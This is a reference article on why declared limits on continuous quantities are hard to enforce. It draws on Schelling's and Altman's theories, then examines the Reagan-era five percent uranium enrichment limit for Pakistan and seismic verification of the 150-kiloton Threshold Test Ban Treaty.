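# The Credibility of Red Lines on Continuous Quantities

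## What a red line is and why a smooth scale makes one hard to defend

A red line is a limit that one party declares and threatens to punish another for crossing. Governments have drawn red lines against invasions, nuclear programmes and poison gas, and in the 2020s lawmakers, companies and diplomats began to discuss similar limits for artificial intelligence. The phrase took on this meaning in the 1970s and has since largely displaced the older "a line in the sand".

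Some red lines forbid an act that a state either commits or does not, such as sending an army over a border. Others limit a continuous quantity, which varies by degrees with no natural break. The standard example is uranium enrichment, the share of the isotope U-235 in a batch of uranium, which can take any value from below 1 percent in natural ore to the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers want. The yield of a nuclear explosion, the range of a missile and the amount of computation used to train an AI model are also continuous.

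Limits on continuous quantities are hard to defend because a party that goes slightly over does almost no more harm than one that stays slightly under, while punishing the offender may be expensive or dangerous. The threat of punishment is therefore hard to believe at the limit, where it is supposed to work. Much of the theory that explains this goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

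### A threat joined to an assurance

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. An army can seize a town regardless of what the inhabitants want, but coercion works only if the victim decides to comply. The victim therefore has to know which behaviour will bring pain and which will avoid it. Someone who expects to die whatever he does has no choice to make, so a threat needs what Schelling called "the corresponding assurance" that complying will avoid the pain.

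A red line combines a threat to punish a government that crosses the limit with a promise to leave it alone if it stays below. Both matter because together they determine how much compliance lowers the government's risk of attack. Suppose a government expects an attack with probability 0.7 if it crosses the limit and 0.1 if it does not. Compliance then lowers its risk by 0.6, which is a good reason to comply. If it comes to expect an attack with probability 0.6 even when it stays below the limit, compliance lowers its risk by only 0.1, though it believes the threat as firmly as before. A declarer can therefore undermine a red line by seeming determined to attack anyway, as well as by seeming unwilling to carry out its threat.

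A red line on a continuous quantity implies a rather specific assurance about what will go unpunished. A government that threatens to punish uranium enrichment above 20 percent has more or less promised not to punish enrichment to 19.9 percent.

An article on Iran in The American Interest, a US foreign-policy magazine, gives a wider definition, under which red lines are acts or situations that "mandate corresponding actions in response". On that account, they serve both to deter and to help a government judge whether a situation has become serious enough to react to. A line that serves only the second purpose needs no assurance, and the government need not tell anyone where it is. The difficulty with smooth scales concerns declared lines.

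### Four weaknesses

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) described a crisis as a contest between a challenger and an opponent. The challenger tries to make a gain by fait accompli, taking it unilaterally and leaving the other side to accept the loss or escalate, and the opponent draws red lines to prevent this. Altman argued that a red line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. He and Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, later applied this scheme to nuclear programmes.

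An invented dispute illustrates all four problems. A downstream country wants to stop its upstream neighbour from draining a shared river, and it threatens to close the border to trade. If it forbids the neighbour to take more than 40 percent of the flow, the line is *arbitrary*, because nothing distinctive happens at 40 percent and the neighbour can fairly ask why the limit is not 39 or 41. If it forbids "excessive" withdrawals, the line is *imprecise*, because the two governments will not agree on what is excessive. A ban on pumping from the groundwater that feeds the river is *unverifiable* if the wells are on farms that the downstream country cannot inspect. A ban on new dams is *incomplete* if the neighbour can dig a canal instead.

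Stating a red line as a number, such as 40 percent, makes it precise, but on a smooth scale some arbitrariness is nearly unavoidable. The other two weaknesses can also appear, since instruments have a margin of error and the number is usually a proxy for some danger that has other causes. The main way to avoid arbitrariness is to choose a salient limit, one that stands out from its neighbours so that both sides recognise it without argument. Zero is the obvious candidate. Schelling made a related point about territory in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his book. A state can call its homeland inviolate only if it knows exactly what it means by "homeland", and a country with protectorates and half-attached territories invites others to test which parts it would fight for.

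Altman's evidence also concerns territory. In his data on land grabs since 1918, two-thirds targeted a gray area, either an island awkwardly located between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. States also gained land far more often by taking it than by coercing the owner into ceding it. Gray areas presumably make up well under two-thirds of the world's territory, but a count would make the figure more informative. The figure does not measure how well limits on enrichment or missile range hold.

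Red lines also differ in what they limit. A capability line limits what a state could build, a weaponization line limits its decision or work to build a weapon, and a use line limits its use of the weapon. The argument about Iran in the early 2010s was largely about which of these lines to draw. The proliferation scholars Hymans and Gratias contrasted President Barack Obama's line, no Iranian nuclear weapon, with that of the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, no Iranian nuclear weapons capability. They traced the difference to Netanyahu's implicit assumption that a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, is as good as a bomb. Capability grows by degrees, so capability lines are the most arbitrary. Weaponization involves a real decision, but officials can make it in private and outsiders may miss it. Use is the easiest to recognise, but by then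 the state already has the weapon. Some scholars prefer a line at the first nuclear test, which Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, called a "shiny bright signal". He conceded that Israel apparently acquired weapons without a test, and that India, which described its 1974 explosion as peaceful, met a fairly tame reaction.

### The marginal problem

Suppose that each percentage point the upstream neighbour takes above 40 percent does 5 units of harm to the downstream country's farmers, and that closing the border would do 30 units of harm to its exporters. When the neighbour goes to 41 percent, closing the border would do more harm than the extra point, so the government protests and leaves the border open. It does the same at 42 percent for the same reason. By 50 percent, the ten steps have done 50 units of harm, well above the 30 from closing the border, but no single step did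 enough harm to justify closing it.

The usual name for this is salami tactics. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the term dates at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, slice by slice. Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, where a superpower could begin an intrusion "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and enlarge it imperceptibly. In an example from *Credible Commitments*, a text on threats and promises, the United States promises to fight with nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacks Western Europe, and the Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, which is plainly not an invasion but is a step toward one.

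Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that a child invented the tactic. A parent tells the child not to go in the water, so he sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Next he wades about, arguing that going back and forth averages out. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

The downstream government went wrong by comparing 30 with 5 every time and leaving other things out of the sum. A fuller account says that it has reason to enforce its line when

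d + V + A ≥ K

where d is the harm of this violation, V the value of preventing later ones, A the cost the declarer bears if others see it back down, and K the cost of acting. The inequality is this reference's own bookkeeping and not a formula from the literature. Its units are notional, and its only job is to keep track of which consideration an argument is really about.

At the first step, d is 5. If the government expects all ten steps, and closing the border now would prevent the other nine, V is 45. The left side is then 50, so the government should act at once, even if A is zero. In theory, then, a declarer who looks ahead can avoid the marginal problem.

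In practice V depends on guesses about whether the punishment will work and whether the neighbour would have stopped anyway. If the punishment has only an even chance of stopping the neighbour, V falls to 22.5 and the left side to 27.5, so leaving the border open is again the better choice. If there is an even chance that the neighbour never meant to go past 41, even a perfectly effective punishment saves only 22.5 in expectation, and the result is the same. A neighbour that intends to reach 50 therefore has a strong reason to say at every step that it will go no further.

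Waiting for better evidence has its own cost, because V shrinks as the steps run out. At the fifth step, five more remain, so d and V together make exactly 30. At the sixth they make 25. By then the neighbour's pattern is hard to deny, the farmers have lost 30 units, and the government has less reason to act than it had in the beginning. (This depends on the harm being even. If the last few points of water were the ones that ruined the farms, V would stay high until near the end.)

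The inequality simplifies in two other ways. Counting d in favour of punishment assumes that punishment undoes the violation, so that the neighbour goes back to 40. If it cannot, d is already lost and only V and A can justify punishing. The inequality also treats the choice as one between punishing and doing nothing. Shortly after a crossing, the violator may well fear retaliation, and a declarer that moves quickly can sometimes get a concession in return for not punishing.

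### Why a challenger takes small steps

The upstream government does not know K, V or A. If it went from 40 to 50 percent in one move, d alone would be 50 and the border would close regardless of the other terms. Ten small steps would get it the same water, and each one is a test. If it takes 41 percent and nothing happens, it learns that its opponent's total falls short of K. It risks little, because it can always go back to 40 and blame a faulty meter. If a step of 5 is tolerated, it might try one of 8. It keeps the steps small because it is uncertain. If it knew that V and A were zero, two jumps of 25 would do just as well.

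Salami tactics are well known but rare, at least for land. Since 1918, there have been only a few pairs of states in which one repeatedly took small pieces of territory from the other in peacetime, including India and China around 1959–62 and Ecuador and Peru over many decades. Land grabs typically happen in a single step. One plausible reason is that a border is already a salient limit, so even a small crossing is conspicuous. A point on a percentage scale lacks that salience, so I would not take much comfort from the rarity of these tactics over land when considering limits on quantities.

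### How each remedy changes one term

The most direct remedy is to raise d by putting the line where the danger jumps. If the river's fish die once the neighbour takes more than half the water, the step from 50 to 51 percent might do damage of 35, which exceeds K even without V or A. But most smooth scales have no such jump, or it comes so late that the declarer would want to stop the other side earlier.

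Sometimes a declarer can create a sharp break on a smooth scale. Altman's slides for the research firm NSI (2018) state that a clear declaratory policy "is no panacea" against faits accomplis and that tripwires are often the best tool, with West Berlin as the precedent. The small Western garrison there could not have held off the Soviet army, but nobody could take the city without killing American, British and French soldiers, so a small seizure was impossible. Altman also warned that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation. The closest equivalent for a quantity is an arrangement under which a state cannot exceed the limit without doing something conspicuous, such as breaking an inspector's seal.

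V rises when both sides believe that one step predicts the rest. Schelling's illustration was a Soviet seizure of California. If the United States let California go, he argued, nobody in Moscow would believe that it would fight for Oregon or Florida, and if it then attacked in full force over Texas, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise". The argument is weaker on a smooth scale, because taking 41 percent of a river looks very much like taking 40, which was allowed. The declaration has to create the difference. Once the downstream country has named 40 as the limit, taking 41 is defiance. A salient limit also helps. Schelling thought a stand at the Mississippi slightly less implausible than one on any other line nearby, because there is a river there. But he cautioned that neither side fully controls what the other expects.

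Lebovic's more basic objection is that arguments about measurable limits are mostly disguised arguments about the other side's intentions. American hawks and doves fought for years over Soviet missile numbers and payloads. The dispute eased when the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and then agreed to cut its long-range ones, although the structure of its nuclear force had not changed much. In the terms used above, d stayed roughly where it was and V collapsed. I think Lebovic is right about where V comes from, but his argument doesn't much help a government that has to act before it knows what the other side intends.

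Public commitment raises A. A prime minister who has promised on television to close the border will face a penalty for leaving it open, and if that penalty is 25, even an isolated violation is worth punishing. But a promise that raises A too little can leave the government worse off than silence. With V at zero and A at 15, the left side is 20, so the government still backs down and loses 20 instead of the 5 it would have lost by staying silent. The American Interest article makes a similar criticism of lines on Iran, which "tend to constrain those who draw them". How large A is, or whether it exists at all, is disputed (see "Whether backing down costs a state its credibility or a leader public support").

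The last remedy is to lower K. If the downstream country can put a tariff on one crop at a cost to itself of 4, then a violation that does 5 units of harm is worth punishing, and so is the next one. But the tariff must cost the neighbour more than the extra water brings in, or the neighbour will accept the tariff and take the water. K includes more than money and soldiers. *Crossing the Red Line*, an article on international law, points out that a state that breaks the law in carrying out its threat loses some of its ability to win cooperation later, and may draw condemnation away from the original violator. The article cites Israel's retaliatory raids in Gaza and southern Lebanon. A threat is therefore less believable if the declarer could not lawfully carry it out.

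### Clear lines and vague ones

People have long disputed whether a declarer should say exactly where its line lies. Supporters of clarity argue that nobody can respect a limit they cannot see. Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, argued that red lines on Iran's nuclear programme would help diplomacy and prevent a war. He noted that Iran, despite its bluster, had proceeded carefully, and a visible line can stop a careful opponent. The Korean War illustrates the danger of a warning that does not get through. In 1950 China tried to tell the United States that it would fight if American forces occupied all of North Korea. Schelling judged that the Americans either did not receive, did not understand or did not believe the message, and that they would never have advanced in so exposed a way otherwise.

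But a clear line also shows what is allowed. The stock example is again Korea. In a speech in early 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea, and a few months later the North invaded. The example is weaker than its reputation suggests, since Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced the Soviets, the Chinese or the Koreans.

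Uranium enrichment is a better example. JINSA, a Washington advocacy group that favours a harder policy, complains in *Our Iran Policy Has Failed* that the United States drew its line at 90 percent and Iran then produced so much uranium just below that level that the line became "a distinction without a difference". The American Interest article had warned of a similar problem with a line at 20 percent, under which Iran could stockpile tons of less enriched uranium, install thousands of better centrifuges and wait.

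A limit on the level of enrichment leaves the amount of enriched material unrestricted. A defender of clear limits can answer that this makes the limit incomplete, and that a second limit, on the amount, would fix it. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but the second limit is also a point on a smooth scale, so it has the same problems as the first.

Governments have often chosen vagueness. *The Thin Red Line* (Tandler 2012) reports that the Obama administration's lines on Iran were still the subject of "considerable speculation and debate" in early 2012. *A Redline for Iran?*, by Brewer and Miller, quotes a later American envoy's warning that Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran's programme got "too close for comfort". Vague wording keeps the other side from confidently advancing to just short of a stated number, and it leaves the declarer free to weigh the circumstances. It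 also makes A small, because nobody can prove that the declarer backed down. This is a serious drawback on a continuous quantity, where each step already looks too small to punish. A vague limit gives the declarer another excuse, that perhaps the line was not crossed at all, and the challenger knows this.

Much of the dispute can be resolved by separating vagueness about the demand from vagueness about the punishment. The North Atlantic Treaty is clear about the trigger, an armed attack on a member, but leaves each ally to take such action as it deems necessary. President Kennedy's warning of September 1962 named offensive missiles in Cuba but did not say what he would do about them. The warning did not prevent a crisis, because the Soviet government had already decided to send the missiles and went ahead. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, point out that an adversary can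 ignore a red line, though they do not think that abandoning red lines is the answer. When a red line limits a quantity, leaving the punishment unstated is useful because a declarer that has not committed itself to an air strike can choose a response mild enough to carry out when the violation is small. The risk is that the challenger will expect the mildest response every time.

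## Pakistan and the five percent enrichment limit, 1984–1990

In September 1984 President Ronald Reagan wrote to Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, demanding that Pakistan enrich uranium to no more than five percent. He did not say what the punishment would be for exceeding that limit. Pakistan later enriched uranium to more than 90 percent, and the United States kept sending aid until 1990. U.S. officials had argued over the letter for weeks, and many of their memos appear in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015), published by the National Security Archive in Washington.

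### The acts Reagan had already ruled out

A 1976 law, the Symington amendment, barred American aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that began enriching uranium for weapons. President Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under it in 1979, after American officials discovered the enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States began sending help to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. The Reagan administration then obtained from Congress a five-year waiver of the law and a multibillion-dollar package of military and economic aid.

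When Zia visited Washington in December 1982, Reagan told him which nuclear activities the United States would not accept. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* lists them: assembling or testing a device, transferring the technology for one, violating international safeguards (the inspection rules for nuclear plants), and reprocessing spent fuel outside safeguards. In May 1984 American officials repeated the list in an unsigned note to Pakistan's foreign minister and added that if Pakistan did any of these things, the United States "would be obligated to terminate security assistance".

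These were limits on acts, and the list was incomplete. Reprocessing yields plutonium, but Pakistan was also working on a uranium bomb, which needs no reprocessing. Kahuta was not under safeguards, so Pakistan could produce weapons-grade uranium there without doing anything Reagan had named. In August 1984 an American intelligence officer judged that Pakistan was at least two years from a significant quantity of bomb material, but warned that India might attack Pakistan's nuclear plants before then.

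In July, a draft instruction to the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, described the new limit without a number, as the low level needed to fuel ordinary power reactors. Hinton saw Zia on 21 July, and that summer Zia told him that Pakistan would not enrich above five percent. The agencies in Washington adopted the five percent figure and asked for it in writing.

### Four wordings of one threat

By mid-August everyone agreed that Reagan should write to Zia, but not on how he should describe the consequences if Pakistan enriched uranium above five percent. A State Department memo of 24 August set out four versions. In the mildest, a violation would "have the gravest impact", a phrase that American diplomats had used before and that the Pentagon preferred. In the bluntest, Washington would "terminate its security assistance program". In the other two, it would be "impossible for us to sustain"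 the program, or Reagan was "convinced" that it "will be terminated".

These last two statements are closer to predictions than to threats, since neither identifies who would end the aid. Zia presumably thought of Congress. That made the warnings more believable, because he could doubt that Reagan would cut him off in the middle of the Afghan war and still believe that Congress would.

A draft memo for Secretary of State George Shultz, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder *0094 31 August 1984*, gives the arguments for and against a firm red line. Supporters thought that if Reagan treated enrichment more gently than the acts of 1982, Pakistan would take it as encouragement. They also expected Congress to stop the aid anyway once Pakistan had material for a bomb. Opponents said a firm line would remove "vital flexibility". The memo proposed telling Pakistan, as part of the nuclear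 talks, that the United States intended to keep aid at about its current level after 1987.

Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, took the supporters' case to Reagan on 4 September. He wanted enrichment above five percent added to the list of acts that could end aid, because producing highly enriched uranium was "no different" from the others. He warned that softer language risked "misleading Zia to expect that our assistance will continue" while he in effect stockpiled weapons. Adelman argued that Congress would "move overwhelmingly to end aid" after a violation, so only a plain warning could protect American interests in Afghanistan. His argument was good if he was right about Congress, but Congress let aid continue until 1990.

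In his letter of 12 September, Reagan thanked Zia for his assurance to Hinton and wrote that enrichment above five percent "would be of the same significance" as the activities he and Zia had discussed in 1982, and "would have the same implications for our security program and relationship". Reagan implied that he would cut off aid but did not write it, though some later accounts say he made that threat. The penalty could be inferred from the May note, which had stated it for the earlier activities. Hinton's draft talking points for delivering the letter mentioned no penalty but included an assurance that Washington remained "fully committed to supporting you in our common effort".

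### A reply without the number

Zia answered on 7 November in a letter that congratulated Reagan on his re-election but did not mention the five percent limit. He wrote that Pakistan had "no intention whatsoever to manufacture or explode a nuclear device" and was enriching uranium only for research and fuel, not to make "highly enriched weapons grade uranium". He promised to do nothing to embarrass the administration. He also admitted to "some misgivings about the value of unilateral gestures", because India had refused mutual inspections.

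The staff of the National Security Council found this disappointing and wanted to press for limits that the United States could verify, but their memo of 20 November gave the existing limit as three percent. John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, wrote on the memo that Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, thought "we were in good shape with the earlier 3%" commitment, and that he had tried to "disabuse him of this warm feeling". So ten weeks after the letter, some of the people responsible for the red line had forgotten the correct figure. They evidently remembered only that the limit was based on reactor fuel, which typically contains between three and five percent U-235.

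Officials considered sending a tough reply and delaying notification to Congress of a missile sale. Instead, on 5 March 1985, the administration notified Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder air-defence missiles. Armacost said soon afterwards that Pakistan's assurances had "heartened" him.

### Past the limit

Adelman returned to the subject in a June 1986 memo to the national security adviser, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1986). He wrote that Zia had broken his pledge and that when American officials showed him the evidence the previous April, "he lied to us again". Pakistan had continued to produce highly enriched uranium since then and had enough for at least one bomb, which roughly matched the 1984 estimate of two years.

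Adelman complained that Washington had only "jawboned", and that more words without action would teach Zia that he could lie "with impunity". Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, was due in Washington in July. Adelman wanted Reagan to tell Junejo that he had ordered a review of the enrichment problem and had halted all action on military sales until the review ended on 30 September. This was a mild punishment that Reagan could easily reverse. Adelman expected it to work because Zia already had some bomb-grade material, and so would give up less by stopping, and because Zia valued American arms highly.

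Adelman acknowledged that Zia might refuse, in which case "we may well have to reverse ourselves", or might reduce his help to the Afghan rebels. Although Adelman argued harder for the red line than any other official, he assumed that "we would not want to terminate aid", which was the full penalty.

The State Department's briefing book for Junejo's visit suggested only hinting that Congress would be difficult. Junejo publicly reaffirmed the five percent limit, which Pakistan had already broken, according to Adelman.

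In July 1987, customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy a special steel for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The clearest statement of how far Pakistan had gone came the next month, when Armacost told Zia that, according to American information, "enrichment levels above 90 have been achieved at Kahuta". Zia laughed off the charge and replied that the United States "will have to accept my word". The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) reproduces the embassy's account of the meeting.

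### The Pressler certifications and the cut-off

Congress had meanwhile set its own limit. In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted to make aid conditional on a certification that Pakistan neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The White House and its allies won a weaker version, the Pressler amendment, which would stop aid unless the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one.

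This moved the limit from enriching uranium to possessing a weapon, a much later stage. Even so, Adelman doubted in 1986 that his agency could support a certification, because the administration had defined possession to include having all the parts needed to assemble a device quickly. The State Department maintained that Pakistan "does not possess a device", although it wrote in its own briefing book that Kahuta could make enough uranium for several devices a year. Reagan issued the certification that autumn.

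The Pervez arrest revived the argument. In *The Pakistani Procurement Cases* (July 1987), Adelman wrote that Pakistan was already violating the red line and that presidential credibility would suffer further unless Reagan cut off aid. This time he could cite a law, the Solarz amendment of 1985, which penalised countries that smuggled nuclear goods out of the United States. He thought Reagan should waive it only if Pakistan stopped the smuggling and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above five percent. The State Department replied that a break with Pakistan would weaken Reagan at a critical stage of talks with Moscow on Afghanistan. In November Adelman was still urging more pressure in *A Strategy on Pakistan* (1987), while Shultz, according to a summary of *Certification on Pakistan* (1987), recommended that Reagan certify again, which he did. Congress showed its displeasure by letting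 the Symington waiver lapse for a while, then renewed it for two and a half years instead of the six that Reagan wanted.

Presidents certified Pakistan every year from 1985 to 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify it, and the aid stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *'83 Memo Warned of Pakistan Nuclear Effort* (1992) reported that the State Department had known of an active weapons project since 1983.

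### Which weakness did the damage

American officials believed that Pakistan had gone from reactor fuel to bomb material, which is as large a violation as an enrichment limit allows. Arbitrary limits invite opponents to exceed them in small steps, but Zia did not do this, so Washington never had to decide whether enrichment to six or seven percent was worth a crisis.

The vague penalty is a more plausible explanation. Adelman thought so in 1984, and an explicit letter might have made Zia hesitate. But Zia had already heard the penalty stated explicitly. The May note spelled it out, and in October 1982 Reagan's envoy Vernon Walters had warned him that American aid was in "grave jeopardy". Weeks later, Shultz told Reagan that there was "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances". The administration still went ahead with the sale of F-16 fighters, including an advanced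 radar-warning system that the CIA's deputy director had advised against releasing. By 1984 Zia had good reason to discount any written warning from Washington.

The Pressler amendment is the closest thing to a test of this point. Its penalty was explicit and took effect by default, but aid continued for five years because the president decided whether the condition had been met. James Leach, a Republican congressman, saw the same problem with the Solarz amendment. He said it put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and suggested partial cuts instead.

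The remaining explanation is the Afghan war. The CIA judged in September 1985 that if Washington cut off aid over the nuclear programme, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up work on the bomb, and might even fall from power. On that view, enforcement would have harmed the resistance without restraining the nuclear programme, so neither part of the condition for enforcing a red line was met. The war also explains the vague letter, since the flexibility officials wanted to keep was mostly the freedom to continue the aid.

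As the Pakistani newspaper Dawn points out, the aid ended soon after the war in Afghanistan became less important to Washington. The timing does not match exactly, since Bush certified once more in autumn 1989, after Soviet troops had left that February. Pakistan's programme may also have advanced further by the time he refused. But American officials had known about the weapons work for years, so learning of it cannot fully explain the cutoff.

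Poor verification helped American officials put off the decision. Pakistan rejected independent checks as an intrusion on its sovereignty. In mid-August 1987, after Armacost had accused Zia of passing 90 percent, officials were still reviewing a proposal from Adelman's agency for open technical monitoring of the five percent limit. American intelligence was good enough to convince the officials who read it, but an inspector's report would have been much harder to ignore. Burr found that some officials feared hearing the truth from Pakistan, because they could not then have made the certification to Congress.

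### Whether a better number would have held

If Reagan had set the limit at 20 percent, Pakistan would have passed that too. Zia did not keep to the limit in his own letter, which ruled out weapons-grade uranium and was about as generous as anyone could propose.

The more serious suggestion is a limit of zero, the most salient point on the scale. The United States had in effect already tried this, since the Symington amendment penalised the enrichment programme itself. Carter enforced that limit in 1979, when the United States had little to lose by doing so, and Congress waived it once the Soviet invasion made Pakistan the route into Afghanistan. The limit was equally salient before and after the invasion, so its salience cannot explain the change in enforcement. Enforcing it also did not stop the work at Kahuta. By June 1979 the State Department was already saying that its efforts in the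 region had "reached a dead end".

The ban on testing is the best evidence that a better-chosen limit could have worked. Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon until 1998, days after India had done so. A test would have been public, and no president could then have certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Zia also seems to have taken his promise not to embarrass Reagan more seriously than his promise about five percent. However, a test in the 1980s would probably have led India to test too, which gave Pakistan a reason to hold back regardless of what Washington said. Pakistan also may not have needed to test. Handwritten notes on a State Department paper from June 1985 suggest that Energy Department experts thought it could have "high confidence" in its weapons without a test.

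## Judging violations within the margin of error: the 150-kiloton test limit and Iraq's 150-kilometre missile limit

Pakistan went so far past five percent that American officials did not have to argue about the accuracy of their instruments. In two other cases the apparent excess was small. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. UN Security Council resolutions after the 1991 Gulf War limited Iraq's ballistic missiles to a range of 150 kilometres. Neither limit was a red line that one government drew alone, but both raise the question of whether a reading slightly over a limit proves a violation. For most of a decade, the United States accused the Soviet Union, probably wrongly, of breaking the test limit. The first Iraqi missiles were destroyed about five weeks after UN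 inspectors reported that they exceeded the range limit.

### Why 150 kilotons, and how to measure it from abroad

Nothing distinctive happens at 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency first recommended 75. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that the Pentagon insisted on at least 150. A Soviet negotiator recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the delegations had left the number to their leaders and he had expected 100, 200 or 300. Both governments accepted 150, so its arbitrariness caused little trouble later.

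Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" of the 150-kiloton limit a year would not be violations, though either side could ask for consultations. Americans called this the "whoops" clause, and it gave no figure for "slight".

The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said that they were observing it. The Americans checked Soviet compliance from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union, by a method that the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains in detail. An underground explosion sends out P waves, which compress and stretch the rock like sound and usually arrive first. Seismologists compute a magnitude from them:

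m = log(a/T) + c

where a is the largest ground motion, T the duration of one wave cycle and c a correction for distance. They average m over many stations and then convert it into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a second formula:

m = α + β log Y + b

The constants α and β come from tests of known yield, and b corrects for the geology of the test site.

The Americans had derived α and β mainly from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, so the same explosion there produces a larger signal abroad. If b is too small, the formula overestimates the yield. The American test LONGSHOT had demonstrated the problem in 1965. It took place under an Alaskan island with cold rock, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons,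 compared with the announced 80.

Magnitude is logarithmic, so an error in it multiplies or divides the estimated yield. Seismologists therefore express the uncertainty as a factor. A factor of two means that 95 percent of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield.

### The charge of "likely" violation

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that the formula for estimating yields needed a geological correction but, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested.

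The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the test limit. Pike and Rich (1984), of the Federation of American Scientists, examined the administration's January 1984 report, which listed this among seven Soviet violations of arms control commitments. In a 1985 report, which Reagan quoted in a message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1987), officials wrote with some care that the Soviet Union "has violated" several other agreements but "has likely violated" this one. The administration responded by withholding ratification and demanding better verification.

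The accusers also cited changes in Soviet yields over time. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* pointed out that after the United States lowered its estimates, the Soviet Union nearly doubled the yields of its tests within a year and again appeared to be over the limit. This might mean that Moscow was testing as far above the limit as it could without Washington being able to tell. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown about two years after the signing, but offered other explanations. The yields had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets may have moved their bigger tests from their Arctic site. They had also offered to let Americans calibrate the Kazakh site with explosions whose yields were measured independently. Calibration would sharpen estimates of past tests as well as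 future ones, so offering it would have been reckless if they had cheated there.

In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the charge of cheating on a failure to allow properly for the geology. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest Kazakh explosions of 1976–86 with a larger correction and got 140 to 176 kilotons from P waves alone. The average was just under 150 once they added surface waves, which the hot rock affects less. With a smaller correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above the limit, as did about the same number of American tests by the same method.

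### What one high reading proves

Much of the dispute turned on statistics that Congress found confusing. If k is the factor of uncertainty at 95 percent and the errors are lognormal, the natural logarithm of a reading has standard deviation

σ = ln k / 1.96

which is 0.354 for a factor of two and 0.134 for a factor of 1.3. A test of true yield Y then gives a reading above R with probability

1 − Φ(ln(R/Y) / σ)

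where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If a legal test yields exactly 150 kilotons and estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, a reading of 200 is 0.81 standard deviations too high, and about 21 percent of such tests will read higher. Only 2.5 percent will read above 300, twice the limit. But a country that conducts twenty such tests has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) of producing at least one reading above 300 without cheating. If the uncertainty is a factor of 1.3, a reading of 200 is 2.15 standard deviations too high, and only 1.6 percent of tests will read higher.

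A government has to decide how high a reading must be before it accuses another of a violation. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but produces more false accusations. The table shows both errors for a legal test of 150 kilotons and an illegal one of 300.

| Accuse above | Legal test accused, factor of 2 | 300 kt test missed, factor of 2 | Legal test accused, factor of 1.3 | 300 kt test missed, factor of 1.3 |
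|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 2.5% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 200 kt | 21% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 300 kt | 2.5% | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% |

Better measurement makes large violations easy to catch, but small ones remain hard to tell from legal tests. A government trying to catch 200-kiloton tests might allege a violation whenever it estimates a yield above 175 kilotons. If its estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, it would wrongly allege a violation in about a third of tests at the 150-kiloton limit and miss about a third of 200-kiloton tests. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, it would still wrongly allege a violation in one in eight of the legal tests and miss one in six of the illegal ones.

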